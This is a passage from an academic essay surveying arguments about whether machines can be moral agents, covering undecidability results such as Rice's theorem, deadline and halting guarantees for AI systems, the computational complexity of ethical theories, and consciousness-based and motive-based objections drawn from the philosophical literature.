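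Rice's theorem doesn't support the view that machines can't be moral, because the argument requires a moral program, G. If no program were moral, a tester could always answer "no" and be right. Anyone who uses the theorem to show that moral machines are impossible to recognise therefore accepts that some exist, at least as judged by their outputs.

### The school bus

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, objects that the theorem may not apply to morality, because it covers what a machine computes but not how. He thinks a moral machine's outputs must lead to morally responsible actions, and the machine must also compute them in a morally responsible way.

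Fox's main example is an autonomous bus that is carrying twenty schoolchildren and has less than a second to choose among three paths. It can continue straight over a 400-metre bluff, stop by hitting a cyclist at 30 km/h, or stop by hitting a car full of elderly people head-on, at the equivalent of 65 km/h. If its program runs for too long, the bus goes over the bluff, even if the program would have given a better answer a minute later. Fox considers this the worst of the three outcomes.

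Fox anticipates the objection that nobody would call a human driver immoral for failing to react within a second. He answers that one slow decision doesn't matter much, but a machine that was too slow in almost every moral situation would almost always do nothing, and nobody should call that machine moral.

The proof about M and G fails if answers have a deadline. Suppose B halts, but only after a trillion years. M then gives the same answers as G, a trillion years late. Judged only by its inputs and outputs, M is as moral as G, but its answer comes too late to help the children on the bus. A tester that enforced the deadline would reject M even though B halts, so its verdict would no longer show whether B halts.

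The same trick works for any time limit, including one that grows with the length of the input. A programmer can always slow a program down without changing its answers, for example by adding pointless loops. So if being moral involves a time limit, every moral machine has a slower version that gives the same answers but isn't moral. Whether a machine is moral then doesn't depend only on its input-output behaviour, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply.

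Fox offers the time limit as a conjecture, and he doesn't conclude that a program could recognise moral machines. Facts about how programs compute can be undecidable too. He leaves the question open until someone defines morality more precisely, and suggests that another of his theorems might then show that the question is undecidable. But that theorem doesn't seem to apply, because it requires that some moral machine would stay moral however much anyone slowed it down, and his conjecture rules this out.

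### Verification with a deadline

Other results fill much of the gap, but they don't cover every kind of deadline. Asperti's *The intensional content of Rice's theorem* (2008) extended the theorem to facts that depend both on a program's input-output behaviour and on how fast its running time grows as inputs get longer. It follows that no program can decide, for all programs, whether their running time grows only polynomially. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang's *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics* (2022) extended it further, to other aspects of how programs compute. But rates of growth ignore constant factors. A program that takes a millisecond for every decision has the same rate of growth as one that takes a year, so Asperti's result doesn't cover the one-second limit on the bus.

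Proposition 10 applies to some definitions of morality with exact time limits. For example, a machine might count as moral if it always answers within *cn* + *c* steps and never chooses a certain forbidden act. With a suitable *c*, the switch software in the proof always meets this deadline, and it chooses the forbidden act on some input if and only if B halts. So no program can recognise all the machines that are moral in this sense, even though the definition includes a time limit. The older result therefore settles the matter for deadlines like this one, although Fox is right that Rice's theorem does not.

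The question becomes decidable if the program must answer within a set number of steps and we have a list of the right answers. Such a program can read only a limited amount of its input, so a finite number of tests covers every difference it could detect. The question may still be intractable, because each extra binary signal doubles the number of inputs to test, as each extra passenger did with the boats. A similar result holds for feed-forward neural networks, which pass each input through a fixed series of layers. According to *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026), Agarwal showed that checking such a network over all its inputs is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found a fast general method.

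However, a bus makes many decisions on each journey and can remember earlier ones. Robots like this keep interacting with the world and always respond in finite time, so van Leeuwen and Wiedermann say that Rice's theorem doesn't apply to them directly. They prove a substitute theorem. A robot that always behaves well could also run 100 steps of some Turing machine in each cycle of sensing and acting, and switch to a different set of actions, some of them wrong, if that machine ever halts. The robot would never respond late, but it would behave well forever only if the Turing machine never halts. With the five-state machine that runs longest before halting, and ten cycles a second, the robot would behave perfectly for about 13 hours and then change.

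Wiedermann and van Leeuwen (2022), in *Validating Non-trivial Semantic Properties of Autonomous Robots*, prove a similar theorem for robots with a fixed limit on the number of instructions they run in each cycle. They apply it to the properties of being ethical and being legal. So even if every decision has a strict deadline, no program can determine for every such robot whether it will behave well over its whole life.

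Both proofs need unlimited memory, either in the robot or in an outside computer it can consult, because the background machine may keep using more. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann accept that this assumption is too strong in practice. If memory is limited, checking becomes possible in principle, as with the halting problem, though brute force is usually hopeless.

The 2021 paper has another result that doesn't depend on unlimited memory or on the halting problem. Suppose an inspector had a device that could always tell whether a robot's next action towards another robot would be ethical. A programmer could build the same device into a robot and have the robot do the opposite of whatever the device predicted. The argument doesn't require the device to be a computer, so this obstacle to verification would seem to apply equally to a human inspector, if the robot could find out her verdict before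 acting.

None of these results prevents engineers from building a robot that acts well and proving that it does. Wiedermann and van Leeuwen conclude that designers should make machines correct by construction, instead of building them first and looking for a general test afterwards.

### Timing as part of the process

If Fox is right about the bus, morality depends partly on process, because two machines can give identical answers when only one of them is moral. Faster hardware could be enough to make the slower machine moral, so the difference between them doesn't depend on consciousness or free will.

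But speed is only a small part of a process. An onlooker can see whether the bus turned in time without knowing anything about its program. Fox's condition requires a machine to meet the same deadline as a good human driver, not to reason by the same steps. His other example of an irresponsible way to compute, a machine that needs a data centre the size of the Earth, is also about resources. A bus that looked up its answer in a stored table within a millisecond would meet both conditions as well as one that weighed the cyclist's life against the children's.

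## Machines built to stop in time, and what the deadline costs

A designer who wants the school bus to answer within a second can write the deadline into the program, rather than build the bus first and then look for a proof that it will meet the deadline. Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed this for AI systems in general in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) and developed the idea in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). They accept that, by Rice's theorem, no program can tell for every AI system whether its outputs will always be acceptable. They advise building systems only from parts that are certain to stop, and combining them so that the whole system is also certain to stop.

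The fix is easy and removes the worry behind Passamonti's drone. It is harder to say how good a moral decision can be under a deadline.

### One pass, a loop and a counter

A drone's network for recognising civilians always finishes its pass over an image, because every image takes the same number of steps. A network with three layers of 1,000 units, where each unit takes 1,000 inputs, needs three million multiplications per pass. Melo and colleagues extend this guarantee of finishing to recurrent networks, which feed their results back in as inputs, as long as the designers fix the number of rounds in advance.

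A language model needs many passes because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, adding each token to its input before the next pass. It stops when it produces a special token that marks the end of the text. Nothing in the arithmetic ensures that it will ever produce this token, so developers set a maximum number of tokens.

An agent puts a second loop around the first. A program calls the model, carries out the action it chooses, reports the result back and calls it again, until the model's output indicates that the task is finished. The token limit ends each call, but the calls may continue indefinitely. Some reasoning models are deliberately designed in a way that makes this worse. Melo and colleagues describe a technique that prevents a model from ending its reasoning and adds the word "Wait", so that it continues.

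A counter that covers the whole run restores the guarantee that the agent will stop. If each call can produce at most 10,000 tokens and the agent can make at most 50 calls, the model never makes more than 500,000 passes. The counter must also be able to interrupt a step. Otherwise, an agent that runs code it has written could wait forever for the result without the count reaching its limit.

Melo and colleagues also suggest giving the system a reason to stop, by subtracting from its reward a penalty that grows with time. Suppose the reward is never more than 100 and the penalty after *t* seconds is *e*<sup>*t*/10</sup>. The penalty passes 100 after about 46 seconds, and from then on the net reward is negative whatever the result. Unlike the counter, which works whatever the system pursues, the penalty works only if the system pursues the reward its designers specified. Whether a trained system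 does so is the problem of inner alignment, which the paper set out to solve.

This reverses Passamonti's ranking of machines. He aimed his argument at machines that learn their morals from data, yet a single pass through a learned network is certain to end. A top-down machine may have no such guarantee. One example is a machine that holds its principles as sentences of first-order logic, a formal language with words for "every" and "some", and decides what is permitted by searching for proofs. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any conclusion that follows from the principles, but it may never end if the conclusion doesn't follow. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can always determine whether a conclusion follows.

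For example, a drone's rules might say that every order needs a superior officer's approval, and that an approval is itself an order. To check whether a strike was authorised, a simple prover would look for the approval, then for the approval of that approval, and so on without end. A better prover could detect this loop, but no prover can detect every loop.

A time limit would stop the prover too, and the seventeen-step drone was also a top-down machine. Whether a machine is guaranteed to stop depends on its loops and the limits set on them, and very little on where its morals came from.

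### What the machine does when time runs out

A machine with a time limit needs a fallback for when time runs out. Melo and colleagues describe a filter that could provide one. A second program, the judge, checks each output before the system acts on it. If the judge rejects the output, the system replaces it with a "dummy output" that the judge accepts. A counter can make the same substitution when the machine reaches its time limit.

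The obvious default for the drone is to abort. If it defaulted to striking, guaranteeing that it always stops deliberating would also guarantee that it fires in the cases it finds hardest. But doing nothing is not always safe, since Fox's bus goes over the bluff if nobody steers it.

A more flexible design records the best option found so far and acts on that. If the bus had compared only the bluff and the cyclist when its one second ran out, it would hit the cyclist. The order in which it considers the options matters, because a bus that had looked only at the bluff would drive off it.

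The filter also relies on two assumptions that can fail in moral cases. The judge has to stop, or the system will wait forever for its approval, and every input must have at least one output that the judge accepts. The version of the drone that had to satisfy all three of its commitments at once had no such output. A judge for that drone would have to accept the less bad option, which means weighing the commitments. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice.

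A drone that holds fire because its time ran out counts as having decided if it is judged only by its verdict. It has given an answer, quite possibly the one a person would have given. Passamonti's premise that a moral agent must reach a decision in all scenarios requires no more than this.

The case is weaker by the standard of procedure. Suppose the drone runs out of time over a car park with one civilian in it, and later over another with a hundred. It holds fire both times, and it would have done the same over an empty one, so its reasoning about civilians had no effect on the result. A human operator who can't work out what to do may also hold fire, but she may do so because she can attack the target tomorrow and can't bring anyone back to life. In the drone's case, the designers had that reason, and the drone just stops deliberating when a fixed counter runs out. If it stopped because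 it had compared the risk of waiting with the risk of a mistake, its default would look much more like a decision.

How often a machine falls back on its default also matters. A drone that times out on every mission is harmless and satisfies the halting guarantee just as well as one that times out once in a million missions, but it is useless.

### Checking a machine that always stops

According to Melo and colleagues, if a system is certain to halt, a program can decide other properties of it, including whether its outputs are always acceptable. This is true of a network with a fixed input length. An input of *L* bits can take 2<sup>*L*</sup> values, so a checker can run the network on each one and show every output to the judge.

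With *L* = 10, enough for ten yes-or-no facts about a scene, there are 1,024 cases. A computer that checks a billion cases a second finishes in about a microsecond. With *L* = 80, enough for ten letters of text, there are about 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> cases, and the same computer needs 38 million years. Melo and colleagues give 2<sup>80</sup> as an example of a tractable limit, which seems generous, since a million such computers would still take 38 years. Camera images are far beyond this range. A black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 bits, so the number of possible pictures has 3,011 digits.

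The filter needs much less computation because it checks only the output the network is about to give. It runs the judge once per decision instead of 2<sup>*L*</sup> times in advance. However, nobody learns beforehand how often the filter will have to intervene.

Halting makes alignment decidable only if the length of the input is also limited. The engineer's switch software always stops on time, but by Proposition 10 of Englert and colleagues, no program can judge all such software correctly when inputs can be of any length. A counter that ends the whole run after a fixed number of steps sets the needed limit, since it also restricts how much the machine can read. The engineer's promise set no such limit because it allowed extra time for longer inputs.

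*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* contains a different objection to Melo and colleagues. It grants that a checker can settle the question for one finite machine, though perhaps at an impractical cost, but denies that any checker can do so for all finite machines at once. The reason is a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950: no program can list every sentence of first-order logic that is true in all finite structures. The proof goes back to the halting problem:

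1. For any Turing machine, write a sentence that describes a complete run, from the first step to the halt, on a finite grid of times and tape cells.
2. If the machine halts, some finite structure makes the sentence true, namely the record of that run. If the machine never halts, no finite structure does, so the opposite sentence is true in all of them.
3. A program that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would therefore eventually identify each machine that never halts.
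4. Running a machine eventually reveals that it halts, if it does. The two methods together would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

It follows that nobody can write a checker that takes any safety condition and reports correctly whether it holds on hardware of every finite size. The makers of a drone don't need one, because they only have to check one program on one computer, and can check again if they change either. The theorem also doesn't rule out a proof that covers every size for a particular program. For example, the formula for the weighted drone, 3*mn* − 1 steps, holds for any number of options and commitments.

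### How fast the number of plans grows

A counter can make any machine stop, so the remaining difficulty is how much the machine can work out first. Stenseke (2024) examined this for the main families of ethical theory in *On the computational complexity of ethics*. He had little earlier work to build on. He describes Reynolds's 2005 analysis of ethical actions as embryonic, and his own 2022 discussion of computational limits, published with Balkenius, as more informal.

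Stenseke begins with consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. To separate choosing from predicting, he gives the machine an oracle, an imaginary device that returns the moral value of any outcome in one step. A machine choosing among *n* actions queries the oracle about each in turn and stores the best. By his count, this takes 3 + 5*n* instructions, or 53 for ten actions.

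Deciding in time becomes harder when the machine can combine actions. Suppose a coordinator in a flooded town can open a sluice, send out boats, cut the electricity and start electric pumps. Each action might do good by itself, but the pumps won't run once the power is off, so she has to judge whole plans. As with the passengers for the boats, each extra option doubles the number of combinations, so four actions give 16 plans, or 15 without the plan of doing nothing.

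Order can also matter, since boats that set out before the sluice opens may meet a dangerous current. Counting each order as a separate plan, there are 4 plans with one action, 12 with two, 24 with three and 24 with all four, for a total of 64. The times below assume that the oracle evaluates a billion plans a second.

| Actions available | Plans, ignoring order | Time | Plans, counting order | Time |
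|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 nanoseconds | 64 | 64 nanoseconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 microsecond | 9,864,100 | 0.01 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 0.001 seconds | 6.6 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 210 years |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10<sup>18</sup> | 36.5 years | 2.3 × 10<sup>82</sup> | 7 × 10<sup>65</sup> years |

Stenseke introduces this kind of growth with a diner who wants the best possible salad from a salad bar, but one of his figures is wrong. His 2023 preprint, *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*, and the 2024 article both state that 60 ingredients would take roughly 37 billion years at a billion salads a second. The correct figure is about 37 years (36.5 in the table). He probably forgot to divide by the billion, since 60 ingredients would take about 37 billion years at one salad a second. His other figures, 34 years for 30 ingredients at one salad a second and 13 days for 50 at a billion a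 second, are correct. The mistake doesn't affect his argument, because ten more ingredients would multiply the 37 years by 1,024.

If the values follow no pattern, no method can avoid this growth, because any plan the machine skipped might have been the best. Real choices usually have some pattern. If the actions didn't affect one another, for example, the coordinator could judge each separately and carry out all those that did some good, so 60 actions would need only 60 judgements.

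She could also limit the length of her plans, say to at most two actions. With 60 possible actions, that leaves 1,830 plans, or 3,600 if order matters. She can check that many before almost any deadline, but she will never find a plan that needs three actions.

### Prediction, rules and learning

Real machines have no oracle, so they must predict outcomes. One common tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events influence which others, with a probability for each influence. Stenseke draws one for a trolley case with eight yes-or-no variables, such as whether it is raining, whether the train operators are stressed, whether a trolley has run away and whether someone pulls the lever. Eight variables have 256 combinations of values, which a computer can easily handle. Sixty variables would have 2^60 combinations, the same as the number of 60-action plans.

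The amount of work needed for prediction depends heavily on the network's shape. If each event depends only on the one before it, the work is proportional to the number of variables times the square of the number of values each can take. For 60 yes-or-no variables, that is 60 × 4 = 240, up to a constant factor. For networks of arbitrary shape, exact prediction is NP-hard, and so is approximation with guaranteed accuracy. A designer can require a simple network, but it may leave out an influence that matters.

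Decisions that unfold over time are harder still. Stenseke gives the example of a kindergarten manager who has fewer babysitters than children. An unwatched child may get into mischief, and the manager loses track of what that child is doing. Finding the best way to assign the babysitters is a version of the restless bandit problem, which is PSPACE-hard. This means it is at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Even finding a solution guaranteed to be close to the best is intractable. Planning with incomplete information over an unlimited future is undecidable.

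Rules look easier because a machine that stores the right action for every situation only has to look it up, though somebody has to fill in the table first. Stenseke also works through the Golden Rule, which says to treat others as you would like them to treat you. In one version, the machine checks each action against everyone's preferences. With two actions, five preferences per person and eight billion people, this takes 80 billion checks, or 80 seconds at a billion a second. Finding out what eight billion people want and how each action would affect them would be much harder than the computation.

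Some comparisons do favour rules. In a 2020 study that Stenseke cites, Lindner and colleagues found that under a theory that judges the acts themselves, checking whether a plan is permissible takes time proportional to the plan's length. Under utilitarianism, the best-known form of consequentialism, the same check is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that can be solved with a polynomial amount of memory.

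But rules take a lot of computation to apply when they have to account for what other people will do. In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Finding an equilibrium that gives the players the greatest total benefit is NP-hard. If a machine also models what others believe about its own beliefs, with four models of other agents at each of four levels, it has to solve 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 planning problems, each intractable in general.

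How hard it is to reason with rules also depends on the logic used to express them. One logic of obligation and permission that Stenseke surveys is tractable but can express only fairly simple rules. Richer logics, which can describe time, knowledge or the results of actions, are usually intractable, and some are undecidable.

Virtue ethics is more about being a good person than calculating consequences or obeying rules. Stenseke links it to machine learning because people acquire virtues through experience. Most of the computation then happens in training, and he counts learning among the sources of intractability. One problem is that the training examples may be arbitrarily unhelpful. A machine that had learned about promises only from cases where keeping them hurt nobody would be badly prepared for the boy in the canal.

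### Perfect machines and limited people

From all this Stenseke concludes "firmly" that perfect moral machines are impossible. This is true if a perfect machine is one that quickly finds the exact best answer to every problem these theories can pose. (Some of the results also assume that P ≠ NP, roughly that finding a solution can be much harder than checking one. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.)

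That is a very demanding idea of perfection. Complexity results usually describe the worst case, which a machine may never meet. Stenseke notes that exponential growth is no great concern when the input is sure to stay small, as it is for a drone that can only strike or hold fire. He also considers the objection that people are morally required only to do something permissible, which may be much easier than finding the best act. He leaves this aside because someone would first have to say how far short of the best a permissible act may fall. That is a fair reason, but his conclusion therefore doesn't extend to machines that are good but not perfect.

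Stenseke points out that Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick offered their principle as a standard for judging acts and did not mean people to calculate with it before every choice. So a consequentialist can also reply that a machine could do well by that standard most of the time by following simple rules.

These results apply to people as well as machines. The coordinator in the flooded town faces the same 2<sup>*n*</sup> plans whether she is a person or a program. Stenseke extends his analysis to human morality in the Moral Tractability Thesis. The idea is that if human moral thinking has to be tractable, complexity theory limits which problems we can reasonably expect a follower of an ethical theory to solve. It would be unreasonable for a moral philosophy to require people to find the best of 2<sup>60</sup> plans by tonight.

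Computer scientists widely accept that any reasonable kind of computer, including a neural network, can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. If the brain is also a reasonable kind of computer, problems that are intractable for computers are intractable for people too, even if brains don't work like Turing machines. Anyone who argues that the brain is an exception needs to show that people solve large intractable problems exactly, and the ordinary experience of planning a week's errands suggests that they don't.

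This makes intractability a poor basis for the process claim. A machine emulates people if it matches what they do, and people don't find the best plan out of 2<sup>60</sup> either. They consider a few options, follow rules of thumb and settle for something good enough. A program can do all of this within a deadline, though the running times don't show whether it can do it the way people do.

Limits can even make agents behave better. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, although both would gain if neither did. If they play a known number of rounds, perfectly rational players betray each other from the start. Neither has anything to lose by betraying the other in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that players whose memories are too small to count the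 rounds can sustain cooperation, because they can't tell when the game will end.

### Breadth against depth

If no agent can consider everything, it has to choose what to leave out. Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, offer a simple mathematical model of that choice. Breadth, *b*, is the number of people or groups that an agent keeps apart in its thinking, plus the number of relationships between them. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead for which it follows the consequences. The total cost must stay within a budget *B*:

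α*b* + β*bH*<sup>*p*</sup> ≤ *B*

The first term is the cost of describing the situation, and the second is the cost of looking ahead. The constants α and β weight these costs, and *p*, which is at least 1, controls how steeply the cost rises with depth.

Suppose all three constants are 1 and the budget is 1,000. Ten people who all affect one another have 45 relationships, so *b* is 55 and the agent can look 17 steps ahead. With twenty people, *b* is 210 and the agent can look only 3 steps ahead. With forty, *b* is 820 and the agent can't look ahead at all. It could look further ahead by treating the forty as a few large groups, but then it would have to treat everyone in a group alike.

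Both kinds of economy can lead to the wrong act, as Kanwal and colleagues show with a made-up case of content moderation. An online network has two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. A moderator can punish the extremists alone or punish the connector as well. Punishment immediately makes people less polarised but causes resentment, which spreads. The table gives the total value of each policy, where closer to zero is better.

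| Depth | Punish extremists only | Punish connector too |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Unlimited | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks only 2 steps ahead punishes the connector, because this immediately cuts the extremists off from the moderates. At a depth of 10 steps, the resentment spreading through the connector's many links has begun to outweigh that benefit. A moderator who lumps the connector together with the extremists can't punish the extremists alone, and so makes the same mistake at any depth. In each case the loss, which the paper calls regret, is about 0.32. The two moderators share the same values and know exactly how the network behaves, so their mistakes come only from the shortcuts they take to save computation.

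Kanwal and colleagues treat ethical theories as different ways to allocate the budget. A utilitarian agent adds up the welfare of many people. A contractualist agent, which checks whether an act is justifiable to each person it affects, considers fewer people and traces the consequences for them further. Virtue ethics has a depth of zero because the agent acts at once on dispositions it acquired earlier. In computing terms, this is a single pass through a trained network, so the model represents a virtuous agent as the kind of machine that is most certain to stop.

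Kanwal and colleagues describe these sketches as caricatures, but a Kantian would probably object to more than the lack of detail. The model scores every strategy by total welfare over time, so a duty not to lie can only be a shortcut to good results. Kantians think lying is wrong even when it produces good results. Although Kanwal and colleagues say they aren't arguing for any ethical theory, they judge strategies by a consequentialist standard.

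The simple cost formula also leaves out the number of plans an agent has to compare. The paper acknowledges that this number can grow exponentially in the worst case, so the real trade-off may be much harsher than the one between ten people and twenty.

Even so, the model shows how a difference in resources could look like a difference in moral character. A machine with the coordinator's values and way of reasoning but a thousand times her budget would distinguish between more people, look further ahead, and sometimes recommend a different plan. To reproduce her verdicts, its makers might have to give it her limits. Kanwal and colleagues think this would be the wrong aim, since a machine that imitates human judgements may also repeat the mistakes people make when they have too little time.

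## Arguments that the limit lies in the agent

Suppose engineers gave a machine the flood coordinator's values, her way of reasoning and her limited time, so that it always recommended the plan she would have chosen. Many philosophers would still deny that it was a moral agent. They might argue that it doesn't know what drowning feels like, that it doesn't save people for their own sake, or that it could never feel remorse about the people it left behind. These objections are versions of the agent claim. They don't depend on how many steps the program takes or whether anyone can prove that it stops.

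### Consciousness

The plainest argument from consciousness dates from 2009. Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency*, starts from two widely accepted conditions:

1. A moral agent must be able to choose its acts freely, and it must know right from wrong.
2. Both abilities presuppose consciousness.
3. So a machine could be a moral agent only if it were conscious.

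Himma grants that neither condition mentions consciousness. On his account, knowing right from wrong means understanding concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasping basic principles, noticing which facts make a principle relevant, and applying it correctly in clear cases. A program might conceivably do all of this. The second premise therefore relies mostly on accountability. Himma thinks it is irrational to praise or censure something that can't feel pride or shame.

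In *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, Semler (2025) distinguishes praising an agent from the agent deserving praise. If the purpose of praise is to make the recipient happy, there is no point in praising a machine that can't be happy, but the machine might still deserve praise for acting on a moral reason. Similarly, a person can deserve a posthumous medal even though it can't make her proud, but she was conscious when she earned it.

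Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives a fuller account of what consciousness contributes. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary duplicate of a person that is physically identical but has no experiences. It screams when it touches a hot stove but feels no pain. A moral zombie would give to charity and apologise for its mistakes without feeling empathy or guilt. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent, and that algorithms are like it in the tasks they take over from people. The table lists the steps of her argument beside the replies that Semler makes or would make.

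| Argument from sentience | Reply |
|---|---|
| A moral agent acts for moral reasons and can answer for its actions. | Agreed. |
| Acting for moral reasons requires understanding why harm matters. | Agreed, but this understanding consists of abilities such as explaining why an act is wrong and judging similar cases. |
| Nobody can understand what it means to inflict pain without having felt any. | An agent could know that pain is bad, who is in pain and what they want, without ever having felt pain. |
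| Reasons move an agent only if it can feel their pull. | A desire for others to be well off can move an agent without any feeling. |
| Algorithms feel nothing, so they are not moral agents. | The lack of feeling doesn't settle the question. |

The third step is the crucial one. Véliz requires only some experience of pleasure and pain, not experience of every kind of pain, since someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Semler asks how such limited experience could support so much moral understanding. Ordinary sadness doesn't tell a person what depression is like, and nobody knows how an octopus feels when it suffers, yet people can understand why it is wrong to hurt one.

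However, everyone in these examples has felt something. Semler acknowledges this limitation, since there is no known case of a being that understands morality without any consciousness. An earlier step in the case for nonconscious agents has the same gap. Semler points out that believing Switzerland is a country doesn't feel like anything, and infers that belief doesn't require consciousness. But perhaps a state that feels like nothing is a belief only if it belongs to a conscious mind, much as a silence in a piece of music is a rest only because of the notes around it. Semler's more modest conclusion, that defenders of the consciousness condition now have to explain what feeling adds, seems right.

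Gudmunsen (2023) argues in *Artificial Moral Agency* that consciousness can't be part of what people look for in a moral agent, because they are good at telling who is a moral agent but can't tell whether anyone else is conscious. The obvious reply is that people do know that other humans are conscious, so Gudmunsen limits the argument to non-humans. This weakens it, because people have much less practice at identifying non-human moral agents and often disagree about them. A concept can also have a condition that its users can't check, just as people recognised gold long before anyone could count the protons in its atoms.

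### Feeling and getting the answer right

Véliz thinks sentience helps people make moral decisions, as well as being a mark of agency. Someone who imagines hurting a friend may wince, and that feeling guides her. An algorithm has to use proxies, such as whether people cry. A robot that tried to avoid making anyone cry would refuse to vaccinate a child. Its designers could add an exception for vaccinations, but it would go wrong again in the next case they hadn't foreseen.

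Véliz rejects Moor's distinction between explicit and full ethical agents. She believes that only a sentient agent could reliably identify moral problems and respond well to them, and therefore that the two categories contain the same agents.

Véliz's own zombie example makes this hard to maintain. A complete moral zombie feels nothing but behaves exactly like a person, so it makes the right choice and takes the child to be vaccinated. If a real robot gets it wrong, the lack of feeling can't be the whole explanation, because the zombie feels nothing either. The robot's program must also differ from whatever goes on in the zombie's brain. Véliz could reply that engineers will never build anything so close to a person. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering and doesn't follow from what moral agency is.

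Graff (2024), in *Moral sensitivity and the limits of artificial moral agents*, observes that critics of machine ethics, including Véliz, don't always make clear whether they deny that machines can be full moral agents or that machines can even be "functionally moral", which requires only acting well. Véliz's zombie argument supports only the claim that machines can't be full moral agents.

### Language models and persuasion

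In 2021, Véliz could illustrate the difference between people and algorithms by saying that nobody can persuade an algorithm with a good reason. Her example was software that finds poor and anxious people and shows them ads for expensive, low-quality colleges. The software doesn't consider whether this is right, and it can't quit for more ethical work.

Language models have blurred this contrast. A user can often change a model's recommendation without reprogramming it, by mentioning a consideration it left out. Models also sometimes decline tasks and give moral reasons. Véliz could answer that training has made the model respond to words this way and that nothing matters to it. If so, persuasion no longer distinguishes people from machines, and the argument has to rely on feeling alone.

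Semler's criteria are for nonconscious agents in general, but they can be applied to language models. An agent that responds to moral reasons has to notice morally relevant facts, treat them as counting for or against an act, and decide differently when the facts differ. Suppose Aleks can take a short path home that would injure a bystander or a longer one that would injure nobody. He responds to moral reasons only if he notices the bystander, counts the injury against the short path, and would take that path if it were clear.

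Semler adopts the philosopher Alison Hills's list of abilities for moral understanding, which include following someone's explanation of why an act is wrong, explaining it in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion about a similar case. Language models can do these things in writing. For Semler, that doesn't yet make them moral agents. Semler holds that simple uses of a concept may not amount to possessing it, and that simple chatbots don't qualify. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* also denies that language models are morally responsible.

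On these criteria, whether a model is a moral agent depends largely on whether the reasons it gives are the ones that control its choice. Suppose a model recommends giving the last intensive-care bed to the younger of two patients and explains that she is more likely to survive. Researchers could swap the two patients' chances of survival and ask again. If the model still chose the younger patient but gave a different justification, survival was probably not its reason. Researchers could run this experiment without knowing whether the model was conscious, so if consciousness is not a condition of agency, the question of agency becomes largely one about process.

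### Acting for the right reasons

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015 that autonomous weapons would be objectionable even if they always chose the right targets. Besides an argument about whether moral judgement can be written down as rules, they offered one about motives:

1. Whoever decides to kill in war should do so for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason requires an attitude towards it, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act.
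3. Machines have no such attitudes.
4. So there is a moral objection to letting machines decide to kill, however good their decisions are.

They compare the weapon to two soldiers. One is a sociopath who obeys every law of war but feels nothing for anyone. The other enlisted because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, though he kills only legitimate targets. An army that deliberately recruited such men would trouble most people.

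These cases support the first premise, but they don't show that the weapon isn't an agent. The racist soldier is a moral agent if anyone is, and people condemn him because he acts for bad reasons of his own. The sociopath is more like the weapon, but philosophers disagree about whether he is a moral agent. Véliz cites psychopaths, who lack remorse and sympathy, as evidence that intelligence isn't enough for moral agency. Semler replies that they may be bad moral agents, or that other defects in their self-control may explain their behaviour.

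The third premise is easier to judge by considering the seventeen-step drone. Civilians affect what the drone does, but nothing in it represents why their deaths would be bad. It has only weighted commitments, which is how Véliz describes the values of a machine that feels nothing.

Powers (2013), in *On the Moral Agency of Computers*, thinks a more advanced computer could supply what is missing. On his account, something is a moral agent if it acts from its own reasons to harm or benefit a being whose harm matters morally. Its reasons consist of intentional states, such as beliefs and goals, that cause its behaviour. Critics may object that nobody will find a reason among a computer's circuits. Powers answers that nobody will find one among a person's neurons either, because reasons belong to a different level of explanation. This answers the objection well, but it doesn't establish which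 computers, if any, have reasons.

The argument from motives is also compatible with using the weapons. *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), an essay by the philosopher John Danaher, compares a hypothetical human soldier of sound moral judgement who still picks a wrong target 20% of the time with a machine that does so 5% of the time. Over a thousand attacks, the soldier would make 200 such mistakes and the machine 50. The soldier's good motives seem a weak justification for the 150 extra mistakes. Purves and his colleagues accept that a large enough advantage could outweigh their objection, so it counts against relying on machines without setting a limit on how well machines can choose.

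### Decisions that belong to someone

Passamonti's essay has almost the same title as Sparrow's earlier paper, *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), but makes a very different argument. Sparrow argues that the obstacle lies in the nature of ethics, not in how computers work. He draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, who held that moral problems are personal in a way that scientific problems are not.

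In Sparrow's main example, Adam's father is in a coma after a car accident. If treatment stops, his father will probably die, and his organs could save three people. If it continues, his father will probably live for another ten years in poorer health. Adam loves his father and can't decide. He installs an app that very accurately predicts what a panel of ethicists would advise. Adam does what it recommends and sleeps well that night.

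Sparrow expects most readers to find this shallow. Yet nobody would criticise Brian, who uses an app to calculate his mortgage payments, or Charles, who lets a mechanic decide how to fix his car. If the mortgage app is wrong, Brian can console himself that relying on it was sensible. Adam can't do the same, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision. The argument that follows from this can be set out in four steps:

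1. A moral decision belongs to a particular person, who can't hand it over to anyone else.
2. A decision can belong to someone in this way only if it makes sense to think of them feeling remorse about it.
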